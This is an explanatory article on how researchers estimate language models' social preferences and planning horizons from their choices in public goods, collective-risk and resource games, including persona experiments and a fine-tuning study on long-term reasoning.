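Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that an agent's behaviour doesn't uniquely determine what it wants and how it plans. An agent that takes every fish could want an empty lake and plan well, or want a full one and plan badly. Neither observing the agent in more situations nor choosing the simplest explanation solves the problem. Researchers have to add an assumption about how the agent reasons or what it wants.

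Economists face a narrower version of this problem when they estimate patience. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes one solution, which is to find something that changes future payoffs but not current ones. If an agent's choices respond to it, the agent must be looking ahead. Even then, several discount factors may fit the same choices, as *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) proves.

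The growth rate in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' energy experiment nearly meets this condition. While the reserve is well stocked, slower growth has little effect on tonight's supply but leaves less for later rounds. In the comparison with self-interested users, GPT-5.4-mini's depletion matched a discount factor between 0.91 and 0.92, and Gemini's matched one between 0.90 and 0.91. A higher factor means more patience, and both are only slightly above Grok's 0.90.

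These figures assume that each user counts only its own electricity service. In the same calculations, a planner who counts all four users' service preserves the reserve even with a discount factor of 0.90, so agents that cared equally about one another would drain it only if they were less patient than that. The same depletion could therefore have come from selfish agents with some patience or from caring agents with very little.

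### Preferences and planning in one model

Abels and colleagues estimate both together. Suppose an agent finishes a two-player game with X tokens, its partner has Y, and the environment has changed by E. The agent's utility is

U = (1/10)·[m·((1 − a)·X + a·Y) − q·|X − Y| + v·E], where m + |q| + v = 1.

The weight on money is m, and a is the share of that weight that goes to the partner's tokens. An agent with a = 0 counts only its own tokens, and one with a = 0.5 counts both players' tokens equally. The weight on inequality, q, is positive if the agent dislikes a gap in earnings and negative if it likes one. The weight on the environment is v.

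Five more parameters determine how the agent turns these preferences into choices:

- δ is the discount factor.
- ω is the probability that the agent considers only the current round when it makes a decision.
- β is precision, or how reliably the agent picks actions with higher value. At zero, it picks all actions equally often.
- b is a tendency to repeat the previous action, or to avoid it if b is negative.
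- ε is the probability of a lapse, in which the agent picks an action at random.

Let Q(x) be the value of action x over all remaining rounds, with later rounds discounted, and let R(x) be 1 if x repeats the previous action and 0 otherwise. An agent that plans over the whole game chooses x with probability

p_full(x) = exp(β·Q(x) + b·R(x)) / Σ_y exp(β·Q(y) + b·R(y)).

For an agent that considers only the current round, p_one(x) has the same form but uses the current round's value alone. Players choose a whole number from 0 to 10, so there are eleven actions, and the combined rule is

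P(x) = (1 − ε)·[(1 − ω)·p_full(x) + ω·p_one(x)] + ε/11.

Abels and colleagues fit all the parameters at once with Bayesian inference, which combines the observed choices with starting assumptions about likely values. Their assumptions favour agents that plan ahead and choose accurately, but don't favour generous or selfish ones. If selfishness and short planning explain a low contribution equally well, the estimates will therefore tend towards selfishness.

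### One round ahead or two

In an example two-round public goods game, each player receives 10 tokens a round. Each token contributed returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and gives the partner 0.8. The partner contributes 5 tokens in the first round and, in the second, matches the agent's first-round contribution.

A selfish agent that considers only the first round loses 0.4 on each token it contributes, so it contributes nothing. One that considers both rounds also counts the 0.8 it gains when each token leads its partner to contribute one more in the second round. It contributes all 10 tokens in the first round and none in the second, earning 28 in total, compared with 24 if it never contributes. It makes the same choice when it discounts the second round, as long as the discount factor δ is above 0.5.

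A generous agent doesn't need to look ahead to contribute. Each token it contributes lowers its own payoff by 0.4 and raises its partner's by 0.8, so it contributes if a is above one third. The table compares the agents' choices, including their choices when the partner contributes 5 tokens in both rounds.

| Agent | First round, partner always gives 5 | First round, partner will copy | Last round, either partner |
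|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, considers both rounds | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Selfish, considers one round | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generous, with either horizon | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With the copying partner, a first-round contribution of 10 could come from either generosity or foresight, and a contribution of zero means the agent has neither. A last-round contribution reflects only generosity, because there are no later rounds to plan for.

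These differences are harder to detect when agents choose imprecisely. Suppose a selfish agent facing the copying partner has δ = 1, β = 20, ω = 0.25 and ε = 0.11. When it considers both rounds, it contributes 10 about 55% of the time, and when it considers only one, it contributes 0 equally often. Under the combined rule, it contributes 10 in about 38% of first rounds and 0 in about 13%. Researchers need many choices in varied situations to estimate the parameters from such frequencies.

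### Five hundred scenarios per game

Abels and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B each play 500 scenarios of a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a renewable-resource game. The scenarios lasted one to five rounds and varied in their payoffs, the players' initial wealth and the size of the environmental effects. For each model and set of instructions, the researchers ran 100 scenarios ten times and the other 400 once. The repeated runs helped show how consistent the choices were.

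Each partner was a simple program, and the prompt stated its rule, so the model didn't have to guess what the partner would do. Some partners made the same choice every round, some copied the model's choices, and others punished an uncooperative choice for only one round.

The prompt also stated how each choice would affect the environment, though this effect never changed anyone's tokens. Contributing helped the environment in some public goods scenarios and harmed it in others. Where it did harm, an agent that cared about its partner and one that cared about the environment would make opposite choices, which helps to separate the two motives.

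The researchers gave the models 24 personas, each describing a set of priorities in ordinary language. For example, one persona cared only about its own material outcome, and another cared about equality and the environment. One was indifferent to everything, so only the other 23 had definite target weights. A control condition had no persona. For comparison, the models also completed 15 questionnaire-style tasks, such as dictator games.

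### Selfish weights with different results

Without a persona, all three models had an estimated weight on the partner's payoff close to zero in every game. But in the questionnaire-style tasks, they gave their own and the other person's payoffs about equal weight. Even a little concern for the partner would have favoured contributing in some scenarios. At the most favourable settings, a token costs the contributor 0.025 and gives the partner 0.975, so an agent should contribute if it places more than 2.5% of its total weight on the partner's payoff.

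Short planning can't fully explain the gap between the games and the questionnaires. Abels and colleagues used the questionnaire answers to predict the models' choices in the final round of each game, where it makes no difference how far ahead a model plans. In every game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted. The excess was particularly large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where their partners also earned little. These two models' low contributions therefore seem to come at least partly from how they weigh their own earnings against their partners' in games.

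Those weights may depend heavily on what a task looks like. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Do LLMs Want?* that most of the open-weight models they tested split money about equally with a passive partner. When the researchers disguised the task, for example as a currency exchange, the models became more self-interested. They also estimated patience from which job offers the models accepted, and those choices were less consistent than the sharing choices.

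In the resource game, the partner did better even though the models' weights were just as selfish. Harvesting pays less per unit of effort as total effort rises. In one version, a player who puts in x units earns 10 + 0.2·x·(12 − z), where z is the two players' total effort. The pair does best when each puts in 3 units and earns 13.6. If the partner puts in 4, the agent earns the most by also putting in 4, and both earn 13.2. If the agent put in 10 instead, it would earn 6 and the partner 8.4.

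A selfish agent therefore has reason to limit its harvest in this game, and its partner earns almost as much as it would with a generous agent. In the last round of the public goods game, the same selfish agent gives its partner nothing. Judged by the partner's earnings, these models would seem more cooperative when they harvest than when they contribute, the opposite of what the conjecture predicts. The payoff rules can produce this difference without any change in preferences or planning.

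### The same instruction in both games

Persona instructions had large effects in the intended direction. The estimate of a averaged 0.052 across the games for personas meant to ignore the partner's payoff and 0.929 for those meant to count only the partner's payoff. Smaller differences between personas mostly disappeared. Personas with target weights of one third and one half on money had average estimates of 0.471 and 0.484.

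One persona cared only about the environment, so its target weight was 1. Its estimated weight averaged 0.985 in the collective-risk game and 0.879 in the public goods game, but only 0.423 in the resource game. This could mean that models follow an environmental instruction less closely when they harvest than when they contribute, which would fit the conjecture.

The weight may also be harder to infer from the resource game. A purely selfish agent often limits its harvest too, because excessive effort reduces its own return. Some harvests do no environmental harm. If the stock is at its maximum of 25 units and 10 units regrow each round, the players can take 10 between them and the stock still refills. Abels and colleagues don't determine whether the low estimate reflects the language models' choices, the game or the assumptions of their own model.

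### Predicting one game from another

The full model predicted choices in new scenarios better than a version that assumed perfect planning. But that version removed discounting, one-step planning, lapses and nearly all imprecision at once. Any of these could account for the improvement, so the comparison doesn't show that the language models plan over a short horizon. The study doesn't report estimates of δ or ω for each game, so it is unknown whether these models look less far ahead when they harvest than when they contribute.

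Abels and colleagues tested whether behaviour carries over between games by fitting the parameters in one game and using them, unchanged, to predict choices in another. They compared these predictions with those of a perfect planner whose weights exactly matched the persona. The transferred parameters usually predicted the chosen action at least as well as this benchmark, and always did when the target was the collective-risk game.

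The least successful transfers used parameters from the resource game to predict choices in the public goods game. For all three models, these parameters predicted the resulting payoffs and environmental effects less accurately than the benchmark did. Parameters from the collective-risk game predicted public goods choices better on every measure. One likely reason is that choices in the resource game reveal little about how much an agent values its partner, since selfish agents also limit what they take.

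If models cared about their partners when contributing but not when harvesting, parameters from one game would often predict choices in the other badly. The results give some evidence against this, but they are averages over the 23 personas, and the same persona text appeared in both games, so much of the consistency may come from the instructions. The results also don't rule out that models plan an equally short distance ahead in both games, which would ruin harvests but leave one-shot contributions unchanged. The prediction method would still work in that case, because it recalculates the value of each action under the new game's rules.

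### Training a model to look ahead

A more direct test is to change how far ahead a model looks and see whether it cooperates more. *The Memory Curse* tried this with Mistral-7B. The researchers collected reasoning from repeated public goods games, selected passages that considered the long term, regardless of the choice that followed, and trained the model on them. Copies of the model then played games in which each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. When the prompt included the last 80 rounds, cooperation was between 15 and 79 percentage points higher than before the training. The gains extended to three games that weren't in the training examples.

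The training may have taught the model to cooperate as well as to plan, because 98% of the selected passages ended in a cooperative choice. The games use different labels for their options, so the model can't simply have memorised an answer, but a general inclination to cooperate would also carry over between games. A one-round public goods game could help separate the two explanations, because a selfish agent that plans well would contribute nothing, while an agent that had just learned to cooperate would still contribute.

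The effect of visible history may be another sign of foresight. Contributions in the public goods game were often close to zero when the prompt showed no past rounds, and usually much higher when it showed two. A selfish agent that looks ahead would behave this way, because contributing can influence partners only if they can see past choices. But imitation could produce the same increase, and foresight doesn't explain why even longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

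### Limits of scripted games with two players

Telling an agent its partner's rule makes the agent's preferences easier to estimate, but it removes a major difficulty of group games such as GovSim or an ordinary public goods game, where an agent has to guess what the others will do. If an agent harvests heavily because it expects the others to, a method that ignores expectations may classify it as selfish. Abels and colleagues warn that games with unknown or adaptive partners would require a model of those expectations.

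The games also last at most five rounds, so long-term planning probably can't matter much. Each game has only one description. The public goods prompt describes the choice as a community contribution, and the resource prompt describes it as effort on a community resource, so the experiment can't show how models respond to being asked to take from a shared resource.

In one of the two versions of the resource game, the return on effort doesn't depend on the stock, even after the resource collapses. With most partner rules, a short-sighted agent loses no tokens by exhausting the resource. Those scenarios can't show the kind of failure that ended most GovSim runs, in which agents destroyed their own future income.
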